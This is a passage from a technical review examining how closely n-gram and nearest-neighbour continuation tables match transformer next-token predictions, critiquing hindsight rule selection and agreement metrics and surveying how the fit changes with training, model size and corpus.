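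Khandelwal and colleagues give examples of this. One passage describes an early New Zealand rugby team organised by Joseph Warbrick and ends with "Having made a significant impact on the", where the next word is "development". The search retrieved a training passage about Warbrick and the same team, ending in "had a lasting impact on the". The table gave "development" a probability of 0.998, while the transformer gave it 0.124. The total variation distance between the two predictions is therefore at least 0.87, even though the table's text and vectors both came from the transformer's own training.

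Another example is a passage about Anzac Day that appears almost word for word in the training text. The table gave the correct next word a probability of 0.995, and the transformer gave it 0.025, so the transformer clearly didn't behave like a search for the nearest training example. Khandelwal and colleagues picked these cases because the table did much better, so the examples don't show how common such gaps are. They found that the table usually helped most with rare patterns, such as names, facts and near-duplicate sentences.

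The zeros in the table are another source of disagreement. *Memory Decoder* (2025) reports that nearest-neighbour distributions typically give a non-zero probability to only two or three of 50,257 tokens, while a transformer spreads some probability over the whole vocabulary. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore at least the total probability the transformer gives to the other tokens, whatever weights are used.

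Mixing in a table's predictions helps less as the transformer gets larger. Xu and colleagues found that a table lowered perplexity by 15% for the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 but by only 8% for the 774-million-parameter one. The larger model may already make better use of what the table contains, but a smaller improvement doesn't prove that the model and the table agree more closely, because a table that is wrong more often than the transformer also adds little.

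### Retrieval and reasoning

Lower perplexity doesn't necessarily make a model more useful. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that such mixtures can make generated text worse, as infini-gram did. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) tested whether a table helps three transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral) answer questions and solve problems. One of its two tables contained 610 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and the other contained 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks.

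Each table lowered perplexity on text of its own kind and raised it on the other kind. For Llama-2, the general table lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.63 to 9.74 but raised it on textbooks from 7.90 to 8.75.

They then ran nine tests that mostly require recognising patterns, such as whether a review is positive, and eleven that require knowledge or reasoning. The tables tended to help slightly with the first group, with some exceptions. For example, Llama-3's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 71% to 61% with the general table.

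The general table lowered Llama-2's score on the reasoning tests in nine of eleven cases. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 14.8% to 12.1%. The textbook table lowered it less, to 13.5%. But seven of the nine drops were smaller than one point, and Mistral's results on GSM8K barely changed, so the evidence that tables harm reasoning is weaker than the evidence that they fail to improve it.

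One possible explanation is that the search failed to find the right text. To test this, Geng and colleagues built tables that included the test questions and their answers. Llama-3's score rose from 25 to 50 on HotpotQA, where a question usually requires facts from two different articles, and from 56% to 96% on OpenbookQA, a multiple-choice science test. Better retrieval would therefore help, but the HotpotQA score is still poor for a system with the correct answers in its table. When Geng and colleagues tuned the weight of the general table on a few labelled examples from each of these two tests, the best weight was close to zero.

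Some of the errors show why. One question lists three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asks for the number of instruments. The transformer alone correctly answered 11. The search returned contexts such as "with a total completion time of", followed by 10, and the mixture answered 10. The retrieved contexts helped predict that a number should come next, but the correct number is the sum of the items in the question, which a stored continuation can match only by luck.

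In this example, the table clearly approximates the transformer badly. The average results are harder to interpret because the stored text wasn't the models' training data. Geng and colleagues also note that larger tables or larger models might behave differently.

### Networks trained to imitate the table

More recent work trains a neural network to produce the table's predictions without doing the search. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, used a network made only of feed-forward layers. It receives a vector from inside a transformer and returns a next-token distribution $q$. Training lowers the loss

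$$L = \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{kNN}} \,\|\, q) + (1-\alpha)\left[-\log q(t)\right]$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $t$ is the token that actually came next. The first part rewards agreement with the table, and the second is the ordinary training loss. An $\alpha$ of 0.4 worked best. To keep the task from being trivial, the search leaves out the training example itself when it makes the target.

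A network with 1 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes, compared with 40 terabytes for a table of 5 billion tokens. Although the network was trained to imitate the table, it improved Mistral's scores more. Across five question-answering tests, Mistral averaged 32.1 alone, 32.6 with the table and 36.1 with the network. On HotpotQA, the three scores were 21.0, 21.2 and 24.1. A perfect copy of the table would have scored the same as the table, so the extra gain must come from something else. The network was also trained on the actual next tokens, and it may generalise between stored examples, which a search can't do. The finding that tables don't help with reasoning therefore may not extend to networks trained on their output.

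In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained much larger imitators, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using a table of 207 billion tokens from the Pile. These imitators are complete transformers that take the context as input, so they can make predictions without another model's vectors, which were needed only to create their training targets.

Wei and colleagues compared a biology transformer with 1.7 billion parameters to a nearest-neighbour table on 1,024 contexts. The two had the same top prediction in 86.6% of contexts, and the mean total variation distance between their predictions was 0.082. The remaining errors occurred mainly where the table divided its probability among many tokens. The contexts came from the training data, so agreement on held-out text could be lower.

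The result shows that a transformer's parameters can reproduce a table of this kind quite closely. It doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect, since this model learned from the table's predictions, and a comparison in the same study suggests that ordinary training doesn't. Wei and colleagues trained another model of the same size on the same biology text with the ordinary loss, and attached each model in turn to a transformer with 8 billion parameters. The larger transformer scored 4.8 on a biology benchmark by itself, 11.3 with the model trained on the ordinary loss and 20.0 with the model trained on the table's predictions.

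The imitator also reproduced more of its training text. Given the task and the first eight tokens of an answer, it continued with the exact next 16 tokens in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for the ordinary model. When the missing text was a four-word phrase from a different task, the rates were 56.5% and 22.6%. These differences suggest that ordinary training doesn't already lead a transformer to the table's predictions, since adding them to the training loss would then have made little difference. The evidence is indirect, because benchmark scores and copied phrases don't measure how far the model's predictions are from the table's, and it covers only one small model in a specialised field.

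## What an agreement score measures

Nguyen's main result is that a rule based on training counts gives the same most likely next token as a transformer at 78% of positions. A rule turns the last few context tokens into a pattern by keeping each token, dropping it or replacing it with a wildcard that matches any token, then looks up what followed that pattern in the training data. Different rules make different predictions for the same context, and Nguyen got 78% by picking, at every position, the rule whose prediction was closest to the transformer's. This hindsight selection requires already having the transformer's prediction, so 78% is not the score of a table that could predict text by itself.

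### How much of the 78% comes from selection

Nguyen compared four methods using contexts of up to seven tokens. The TinyStories results are for a transformer with 160 million parameters, tested on about 22,000 tokens from 100 held-out stories. The Wikipedia results are for a transformer with 1.4 billion parameters, tested on 20,480 tokens from only ten held-out passages.

| Method | TinyStories: top-1 agreement | TinyStories: distance | Wikipedia: top-1 agreement | Wikipedia: distance |
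|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff, fixed in advance | 56.7% | 0.466 | 43.9% | 0.600 |
| Best suffix rule, in hindsight | 65.6% | 0.381 | 52.8% | 0.483 |
| Best subgram rule, in hindsight | 71.1% | 0.335 | 58.3% | 0.440 |
| Best of all rules, in hindsight | 78.0% | 0.274 | 65.0% | 0.388 |

Backoff here always uses the longest match, like infini-gram with a limit of seven tokens. Suffix rules also use only the last tokens of the context, but the selector can choose any length from zero to seven. Subgram rules can drop tokens from anywhere in the context. The full set has several hundred rules and adds wildcards.

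The backoff prediction is always one of the suffix predictions, so moving from the first row to the second adds no new counts, only the freedom to choose among the suffix predictions. That freedom raises agreement by 8.9 points on both datasets. On TinyStories, this is 42% of the 21.3-point gap between backoff and the best of all rules.

For example, with the toy corpus, suppose a transformer gives "barked" 0.6, "slept" 0.3 and "ate" 0.1 after "the brown dog". Backoff has to use the row for "the brown dog", which gives "barked" a probability of 1, so its distance from the transformer is 0.4. Hindsight selection uses the row for "dog" instead, at a distance of 0.04. If another transformer gave "barked" 0.95 and "slept" 0.05, hindsight selection would switch to the row for "the brown dog", at a distance of 0.05. It matches both transformers closely, although they are 0.35 apart.

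The other 12.4 points on TinyStories are harder to interpret. Subgram and wildcard rules bring in new counts, which may reflect how the transformer uses its context. But every new rule also adds another chance to come close to the transformer's answer. If eight rules each had an independent 20% chance of matching the top token, at least one of them would match 83% of the time. Real rules overlap a lot, so the effect is smaller, but we can't tell by how much from these results. Nguyen's only fixed baseline is backoff, so separating the two effects would require a wildcard method with its choices fixed in advance, or hindsight selection from an equal number of meaningless rules.

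The Wikipedia results have the same ambiguity even without wildcards. Backoff agreement is 43.9% with either four or seven tokens of context, while agreement for the best suffix rule rises from 50.3% to 52.8%. Either the longer matches help at some positions and backoff uses them at the wrong ones, or the selector benefits only from having three more options.

The slightly higher figures of 79% and 68% in Nguyen's abstract come from choosing rules by the largest difference on any single token instead of by total variation distance. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* cites this range and mentions that the procedure selects the best rule for each token.

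### One rule for every token

Nguyen himself describes an extreme case in which the set has one rule for each token in the vocabulary, and each rule gives its own token a probability of 1 in every context. Whatever token the transformer predicts, the selector can pick the rule for that token, so top-1 agreement is 100% even though the rules explain nothing about its predictions.

He replies that these rules would usually be far from the transformer in total variation distance. If the transformer divides its probability equally among $n$ tokens, the distance to any one-token rule is at least $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.5 for two tokens. The distance for his own rules falls from 0.466 with backoff to 0.274, and he takes this as a sign that the larger rulesets really are better approximations.

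The decrease alone is weak evidence, though, because the selector picks the rule with the smallest distance, and adding rules can never make that distance larger. Even meaningless rules could lower the average, so only the size of the decrease is informative.

The one-token rules' distance from the transformer is 1 minus the probability of its top token, which is small whenever the transformer is confident. If the transformer is well calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time, its average top probability equals its accuracy. Nguyen's TinyStories transformer predicts 69.6% of held-out tokens correctly, so the one-token rules' average distance would be about 0.30. That is much better than backoff and only slightly worse than the full ruleset's 0.274. For Wikipedia, the same estimate is 0.45, compared with 0.388 for the full ruleset.

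These are estimates because they assume good calibration. For Wikipedia, we can also calculate an upper limit without that assumption. The transformer gives the actual next token an average probability of 0.438, and its top token is always at least as probable, so the one-token rules would average 0.562 or less. Backoff, with real counts from 4.4 billion tokens, averages 0.600.

The reply therefore holds, but by a smaller margin than the comparison with backoff suggests. The full ruleset does have the advantage of using several hundred rules, while the one-token set would need 32,678.

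An average distance of 0.274 still means that, on average, 27.4% of the probability is on the wrong tokens. Even if someone drew a token from each distribution and coordinated the draws to match as often as possible, the two tokens would differ more than a quarter of the time. The same average could also come from a ruleset that is perfect at 73% of positions and useless at the rest, or from one that is moderately wrong everywhere.

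### Agreement through a shared target

A table and a transformer that both predict the same text well must often agree with each other. If one gives the correct token at a fraction $a$ of positions and the other at a fraction $b$, then

$$\text{top-1 agreement} \geq a + b - 1$$

The two are wrong at fractions $1-a$ and $1-b$ of positions, so the positions where at least one is wrong make up at most $2-a-b$ of the total. At all other positions both are correct, so they give the same token.

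For example, a table as accurate as the TinyStories transformer, at 69.6%, would have to agree with it on at least 39.2% of tokens. Agreement would be that low only if the two were never wrong at the same position. If their errors were independent, both would be correct on 48.4% of tokens, and agreement would be higher if they sometimes predicted the same wrong token. A list of the actual next tokens contains no information about the transformer, yet it agrees with the transformer on 69.6% of tokens, almost 13 points more than backoff does, because the list is always correct.

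Nguyen considers 78% remarkably high given the transformer's accuracy, with some justification. Correct predictions can account for at most 69.6 points of the agreement. At least 8.4 points must therefore come from positions where the rule and the transformer give the same wrong token, which is at least 28% of the transformer's mistakes. Matching mistakes is much better evidence of similarity than matching correct answers. But the selector had access to the transformer's mistakes when it chose the rules, and backoff's 56.7% agreement does not guarantee any shared mistakes.

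In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove the same lower limit for how often two models are both correct. For example, two models that each answer 60% of questions correctly may both be correct on anywhere from 20% to 60% of them. They also compared transformers with compressed versions of themselves and found that behaviour usually changed even when accuracy didn't.

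A common remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image classifiers with people, uses

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen if their errors were independent. The correction can be large. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two independent observers with 95% accuracy would overlap on 90.5% of items, so raw overlap mostly restates accuracy.

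This formula counts two different mistakes as agreement, which is a serious flaw for next-token prediction, where there are thousands of ways to be wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that counts different mistakes as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities. This version was designed for multiple-choice questions, and its estimate of chance agreement spreads wrong answers evenly over the other options. That is unrealistic for next-token prediction, because most tokens in the vocabulary are implausible after any given context.

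Sharing a target also makes two models' full distributions more similar. A model's average loss equals the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty no predictor can remove, plus the model's average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true probabilities. Two models whose losses are both close to the entropy must therefore both be close to the true distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, if each model's loss exceeds the entropy by only 0.02 nats, each is at most 0.1 from the true distribution in average total variation distance, so the two are at most 0.2 from each other.

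There is evidence that this happens when the context is short. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) trained three transformer designs on increasing amounts of TinyStories. The losses for short contexts approached a limit, and loss fell with context length at a consistent rate across the designs. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of GPT-2, a Llama model and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. All four converged to the same loss at each context length, for runs of up to 32 tokens including the predicted one. Das and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the common value is close to the true entropy.

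They also introduced the tree-gram, an n-gram model that learns parameters instead of storing counts. It turns the context tokens into vectors, then merges neighbouring vectors layer by layer until it has summarised the whole context. Tree-grams matched the common loss for runs of up to about eight tokens, then fell behind. An infini-gram table with a capped context, mixed with single-token frequencies, improved only up to runs of four tokens. After that its loss rose and levelled off, because long exact matches became rare.

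Any accurate predictor, whether a table, a tree-gram or Mamba, should therefore closely match a transformer on short contexts. Longer contexts are a better test because the methods start to differ there. However, equal losses prove equal predictions only if the losses are near the entropy, and nobody knows the exact entropy of TinyStories.

### Where the measures fail

Top-1 agreement and total variation distance aren't the only options. The maximum difference is the largest gap between the two probabilities of any single token. The KL divergence is

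$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Each measure can give a misleading result, as these pairs of distributions show. The first two pairs come from Goel and colleagues.

| $p$ | $q$ | Top-1 agreement | Total variation | Maximum difference | KL($p$‖$q$) | KL($q$‖$p$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.51, 0.49 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
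| 100 tokens at 0.01 each | 100 other tokens at 0.01 each | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.01 |

Top-1 agreement gets the first two pairs backwards, as it did with the rows for "dog" in the toy corpus.

The maximum difference makes the third pair of predictions look close, even though they have no token in common. Nguyen points out that this matters early in training, when a transformer spreads its probability almost evenly and so appears close to many bad rules that do the same.

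With the table as $q$, the last pair has the infinite KL divergence that Nguyen wanted to avoid. With the table as $p$, the divergence is finite, but a few positions can still dominate the average. Suppose the divergence is 0.02 at each of 99 positions, and at the 100th the transformer gives a probability of 0.001 to the only continuation in the table. The divergence there is 6.9, more than three times the total for the other 99.

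*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measures the KL divergence from n-gram tables to two Pythia models only at positions whose context is in the table. Comparing stages of training this way is fair because the same positions are excluded each time, but the score doesn't measure agreement on contexts missing from the table.

Total variation distance has the opposite weakness to KL, in that rare tokens barely affect it. If a table gives zero probability to a thousand words that together have a 2% probability under the transformer, the table can never produce any of them, yet the distance rises by at most 0.02.

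None of the four measures takes meaning into account. In one of Nguyen's held-out stories, a rhinoceros named Roxy finds "an icy hill". Where the story has "hill", the transformer's top prediction was "pond" and the best suffix rule's was "lake". Top-1 agreement is 0 here, just as it would be if the rule had predicted "the".

### Easy tokens and long generations

The same story shows how much tokens differ in difficulty. It begins "Once upon a time", and of the 1,258,475 stories in the TinyStories training data that open with "Once upon", 1,257,566 continue with "a". The tokenizer also splits "rhinoceros" into four tokens, and the last is almost certain once the first three have appeared. Nearly any method based on counts will match the transformer on tokens like these.

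The average over all tokens can therefore be high even if agreement is poor wherever several next tokens are plausible. Suppose 60% of tokens are easy to predict and a table matches the transformer on 98% of them. An overall score of 78% would mean the table matches on only 48% of the rest. Nguyen doesn't divide his scores this way, so the actual figures could be better or worse.

The scores also measure agreement on only one token at a time. At each position, the table and the transformer get the same context from the held-out story, even if they disagreed about the previous token. When each generates its own text, a disagreement changes the context for every later prediction.

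If two generators always took their top token and had a 78% chance of agreeing at each step, independently of the other steps, they would produce the same ten tokens only 8% of the time. With backoff's 56.7%, it would be 0.3%. Disagreements probably cluster around the harder tokens, so identical stretches may be more common than this, but they will still end at the first token where there is a real choice about what comes next. The 8% is also hypothetical because the method that scored 78% uses the transformer's prediction to choose a rule, so it can't generate text without running the transformer at every step.

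Small differences in probability also add up. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on text from artificial n-gram models and measured the KL divergence over whole strings, which is the sum of the average divergences at each step. A gap of 0.05 per token becomes 5 over 100 tokens, so the transformer typically gives a passage written by the n-gram model about 150 times less probability than the n-gram model does.

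### Controls for a fair test

The most important control is a rule selector fixed in advance. It could use the context, the length of each match and how often the match occurred, but not the transformer's prediction. A researcher could tune it on some stories and test it on others. The selector would have to be simple, because if a large neural network chose the rules, much of the agreement credited to the table would come from that network. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) uses the simplest option, stupid backoff, as its baseline and counts n-grams in exactly the tokens that each model received in training.

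Shuffled tables would show how much hindsight selection achieves without any relevant information. Each context would get the same number of rules as before, but with rows from an unrelated context, and the selector would work the same way. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control for attention instead of next tokens. Agreement between two models averaged 0.76 when they read the same document and 0.014 when they read different ones. Shuffled continuation tables would probably score much higher than 0.014, since "the" and the full stop are the top continuations in so many rows. If they reached 50%, a score of 78% would be much less impressive.

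An agreement score should also be judged against the highest score a table could be expected to reach, which may be below 100%. Two training runs of the same transformer don't make identical predictions, so a table can't be expected to match both perfectly. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) uses prompts made of one repeated token. The same parameters at two levels of numerical precision gave the same top token only 71% of the time, and Pythia and Mamba agreed on 35%. These prompts are unusual, and the ceiling for ordinary stories should be much higher.

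One pair of runs isn't enough to set the ceiling. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differ only in random seed, which determines the starting parameters and order of the training data. Two of the nine new seeds were much further from the rest, after sudden jumps in their loss during training. A hindsight score could also exceed the ceiling, because the selector can fit the quirks of one particular run, which another run can't do.

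A fair test would also report scores by token difficulty. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) does this when comparing training runs. It gives separate results for categories such as nouns, verbs and function words, because an overall average can hide large differences between them. For tables, it might be most useful to group tokens by how confident a second transformer is at each position. Grouping them by the table's own confidence would be less fair, since a row based on a single occurrence always gives one token a probability of 1.

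## How the fit changes with training, model size and training text

A transformer starts with random parameters, so its predictions match no continuation table at first. A match develops as the model trains, and the table that fits best changes during training.

### From single words to longer runs

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, compared four networks with two simple tables throughout training. Two of the networks were transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, with about 110 million parameters each. The other two were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads tokens in sequence and keeps a running summary of them. One table contained only each token's overall frequency. The other was a bigram table, which used one neighbouring token as context. For BERT and one of the LSTMs, which fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides, it used both neighbours.

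The predictions of all four networks first moved towards the single-token frequencies, then away from these and towards the bigram table, and later away from the bigram table too. Early in training, the predictions followed frequency so closely that some became worse than chance. For example, one LSTM gave the rare word "lollipop" less probability early in training than it had with random parameters. Frequency alone accounted for 91% to 94% of the variation in when the networks learned a word, compared with about 1% in children.

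The toy corpus gives an example of such a sequence for the context "the tired dog". By overall frequency, the most likely next tokens are "the" and "dog", with 7/31 each. The row for "dog" gives "barked" 4/7, and the row for "tired dog" gives "slept" 2/3. A network that passes through these tables in order changes its top prediction twice. It also can't stay close to all of them, because the rows for "dog" and "tired dog" are 0.38 apart. If it is within 0.05 of the "tired dog" row, it must be at least 0.33 from the "dog" row. So a network moves away from the tables for shorter contexts partly because it matches those for longer ones.

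The networks' resemblance to the single-token frequencies peaked and then fell, even though the networks kept getting better at predicting the text. The early match therefore isn't only a side effect of predicting the same text well. Chang and Bergen conclude that the networks temporarily overfit to these frequencies.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen tested longer runs of words in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They cite two studies from 2024 with similar results. Belrose and colleagues found that the Pythia models matched single-token and bigram tables more closely at first, then less closely. Chang, Tu and Bergen found that GPT-2 models became most correlated with single words, then pairs, and so on up to runs of five.

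One study covered 1,418 snapshots of models at different points in training, including Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-2, and 18 new models. The test words came from web sentences that don't occur in any of the models' training data. In every type of model, the correlation between the model's predictions and single-word frequencies peaked first, followed by the correlations with the frequencies of two-, three-, four- and five-word runs. The correlations for shorter runs fell as those for longer runs rose.

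The early part of this sequence ends quickly. Michaelov and Levy (2026) report in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that, for Pythia, the correlations with runs of two and three words peak around step 1,000. By then the models have been trained on about 2 billion of their 300 billion tokens, less than 1%.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen also tried to predict the log-probability that a model gives each word from three numbers: the word's frequency, its 5-gram score, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Early in training, the weight on frequency rose sharply while the weight on the 5-gram score stayed at or slightly below zero. The weight on frequency then fell while the weight on the 5-gram score rose, before both levelled off. When frequency mattered most, the three numbers explained 86% to 98% of the variance in log-probability, depending on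 the model. After the first steps of training, they always explained at least half.

These percentages are not comparable with Nguyen's 78%, because they concern only the probability of the word that came next and don't measure how well the whole distribution matches. However, each snapshot has a single set of weights for all words, and the weights worked almost equally well on words that hadn't been used to choose them, whereas Nguyen selects a rule for each token in hindsight. The fixed weights are therefore better evidence for a general claim that simple counts account for much of a model's behaviour.

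Word frequency still had some influence late in training, when the models gave common words more probability than their 5-gram scores would suggest. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that single-token frequencies can be recovered from one direction in the parameters of fully trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. In Pythia, this direction appears within the first few thousand steps.

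### A pattern that transformers share with other networks

For the phases study, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained 18 new models to test whether the sequence depends on the transformer architecture. They trained six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models on the same text in the same order. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using the transformer's kind of attention. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between any two models' log-probabilities was at least 0.93, even when their architectures differed.

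RWKV goes through the same sequence of phases without attention, so attention retrieving stored continuations doesn't seem necessary to produce it. The phases are therefore weak evidence about how transformers in particular work. Chang and Bergen make a related point about GPT-2 and BERT, which both went through a bigram phase even though their position information starts out random, so nothing in their design favours the adjacent token. The task itself is the more likely cause. Short runs of tokens are frequent and predict a lot, so any network that learns gradually from next-token errors will probably pick them up early.

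Michaelov and Levy found that the time people spend looking at a word correlates more strongly with counts of single words and word pairs than with counts of longer sequences. Human readers resemble the simpler tables in this respect, but this does not show that people and transformers process text in the same way.

The Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and were trained on about 2 billion tokens, roughly where Pythia's match with short runs peaks. The comparison therefore covers the period when all the models are learning common short phrases. Larger differences between architectures could appear later, when the models depend more on distant context.

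### How close Nguyen's rules stay during training

Nguyen found a similar sequence with his more flexible rules. Early in TinyStories training, the transformer's predictions moved closer to those of the best rule for each context length. The distance to rules with up to four tokens of context later began to rise, while the distance to rules with six or seven was still falling when training ended.

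The best rule also kept getting better at predicting the stories after its distance from the transformer had stopped falling. Nguyen takes this as a sign that rule selection improves with training. But the selector always picks the rule closest to the transformer, so it will tend to pick better rules as the transformer gets better at predicting the text. The improvement may therefore be due more to the transformer than to the rules.

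Nguyen also asked which predictions the rules fit well. He trained the same 160-million-parameter transformer five times, changing only the order of the training data, and compared the five models' predictions for about 6,000 seven-token contexts. The average total variation distance between pairs of runs measures how much a prediction depends on data order. For each context, he then found the suffix rule whose prediction was closest, on average, to those of the five runs.

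When the five runs agreed on a context, their predictions tended to be close to those of some rule. As expected, many of these contexts were common in the training data. But the pattern also held for rare contexts, where the row for all seven tokens was often a poor match and the row for a shorter suffix matched much better. Results on Wikipedia were nearly the same. How often a context occurs therefore does not reliably predict whether a table will match. For some contexts that occurred only once, the model's predictions were close to the seven-token row, while for others they barely overlapped with it.

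Part of this relationship is guaranteed. If $V$ is the average distance between pairs of runs, then for any rule $r$

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d(p_i, r) \;\geq\; \frac{V}{2}$$

because the distance between two runs can't exceed the sum of their distances to $r$. If the runs are 0.4 apart on average, no single rule can be closer than 0.2 to them on average. The finding that isn't guaranteed is the converse, that when the runs agree, a rule is usually nearby. Easy tokens, such as the last piece of "rhinoceros", may explain some of it.

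The same experiments led to a way of detecting overfitting, which is when a model keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer on TinyStories for ten passes, long enough to overfit. When the model could see only the last two to seven tokens, its loss eventually rose on the training stories as well as on the held-out ones. He suggests that the model was memorising long passages at the expense of the statistics of short phrases. Training could then stop when the short-context loss on training text begins to rise, with no need for held-out text, though he showed this for only one model on one dataset.

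### Larger models

To test the effect of model size, Nguyen trained three transformers on each dataset for one pass. The agreement and distances below use the best rule, chosen in hindsight.

| | 160 million parameters | 420 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories: transformer's accuracy | 63.2% | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| TinyStories: top-1 agreement, up to 7 tokens of context | 77.9% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
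| TinyStories: distance, up to 7 tokens | 0.275 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| TinyStories: distance, 1 token | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.718 |
| Wikipedia: transformer's accuracy | 50.0% | 52.3% | 54.9% |
| Wikipedia: top-1 agreement, up to 7 tokens | 63.8% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| Wikipedia: distance, up to 7 tokens | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.388 |
| Wikipedia: distance, 1 token | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.768 |

Agreement hardly changes with model size on TinyStories, even though the largest model has almost nine times as many parameters as the smallest and predicts the stories better. Larger models are further from the one-token table, and only the longer rules offset this. When Nguyen chose rules by the maximum difference instead, the fit got slightly worse with size, from 0.141 to 0.157 on TinyStories.

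The phases study found much the same shift over a wider range of sizes. By the end of training, small Pythia models were almost as correlated with long runs as large models were, but they remained more correlated with short runs. The 5-gram score also had more weight in larger models. This need not contradict the falling correlation between Pythia and 5-gram scores from Wikipedia, because the two measures differ. The weight measures what the 5-gram score adds after accounting for word frequency and similarity, and that score is based on counts from the models' own training data.

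None of these results supports a forecast for current models, which can be hundreds of times larger than Nguyen's largest. His three sizes give little evidence about models beyond 1.4 billion parameters, and the simple measures in the phases study explained less of the variance in the largest Pythia models than in the small ones.

Chatbots receive further training after they have learned to predict text, which could make a table of that text fit their predictions less well. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to mathematics problems. They compared Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, before and after this training. Given the same preceding text, the two versions of each model had next-token distributions that differed most at the first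 two tokens of an answer and only slightly after that. A table that matched the original model on these answers should therefore match the retrained one about as well after the first two tokens. The other kinds of training that chatbots usually receive may change their predictions more.

### Correlations with counts in the training text

So far, the tables have worked as general summaries of English. In the phases study, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen repeated their analysis with the corpora swapped, using counts from the Pile for models trained on OpenWebText (a collection of web pages) and vice versa. The results barely changed. Short runs of words have similar frequencies in any large collection of English, so a good fit doesn't show that a model's predictions depend on particular passages in its own training data.

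Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, looked for a more specific link. They matched phrases in questions with phrases of similar meaning in the answers and counted how often each pair occurred in the same document in the Pile. For a phrase $s^x$ from the question and $s^y$ from the answer, the score is

$$P(s^y \mid s^x) = \frac{\text{number of co-occurrences of } s^x \text{ and } s^y}{\text{count}(s^x)}$$

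Suppose "the capital of France" occurs 1,000 times, and 600 of those occurrences are in documents that also contain "Paris". The score is 0.6, no matter how far apart they are. A continuation table would count only the places where "Paris" comes next.

They then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the probabilities that Pythia models gave to the answer phrases. The result depended on the task:

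- On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation was above 0.35 for three-word phrases. It rose with model size.
- On the knowledge questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it was above 0.25 for three-word phrases but fell with model size. It was generally lower for questions that require reasoning.
- On translation, it was not statistically significant at any size.

Infini-gram's probabilities never correlated better than the paired phrases did. At least for factual questions, whether words occur together anywhere in a document seems to matter more than the exact words just before the answer.

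Wang, Antoniades and colleagues call this correlation memorisation and its absence generalisation, but the correlation alone doesn't establish either. A model that guesses at random would also have a correlation near zero, without generalising well. Translation quality was better for languages with more matching phrase pairs in the Pile, so the extra text apparently helped, even though the probabilities the models gave to individual phrases didn't follow the counts.

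In translation, larger models also produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile. But Merrill et al. had found that larger models generate less novel text. The prompts may explain the difference, since Merrill et al. used held-out text from the Pile, which probably makes a model more likely to continue in familiar ways.

### Why a correlation is not enough

The more famous a fact is, the more often it appears in the training text, both in one standard phrase and in quizzes, travel guides and news articles that word it differently. If a model predicts famous facts more accurately, its probabilities will correlate with the count of the standard phrase even if it learned the facts from the other texts.

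Suppose two networks trained on the toy corpus both give "slept" a probability of 2/3 after "the tired dog". One learned this from the two sentences in which a tired dog slept. The other learned that tired animals tend to sleep, partly from text about the tired cat. Both match the table exactly, so no measurement of fit on the original corpus could tell them apart. If those two dog sentences are deleted and both networks are retrained, the only remaining sentence about a tired dog ends in "barked", so the new table gives "barked" a probability of 1. The first network follows the new table, while the second still gives "slept" a fair chance.

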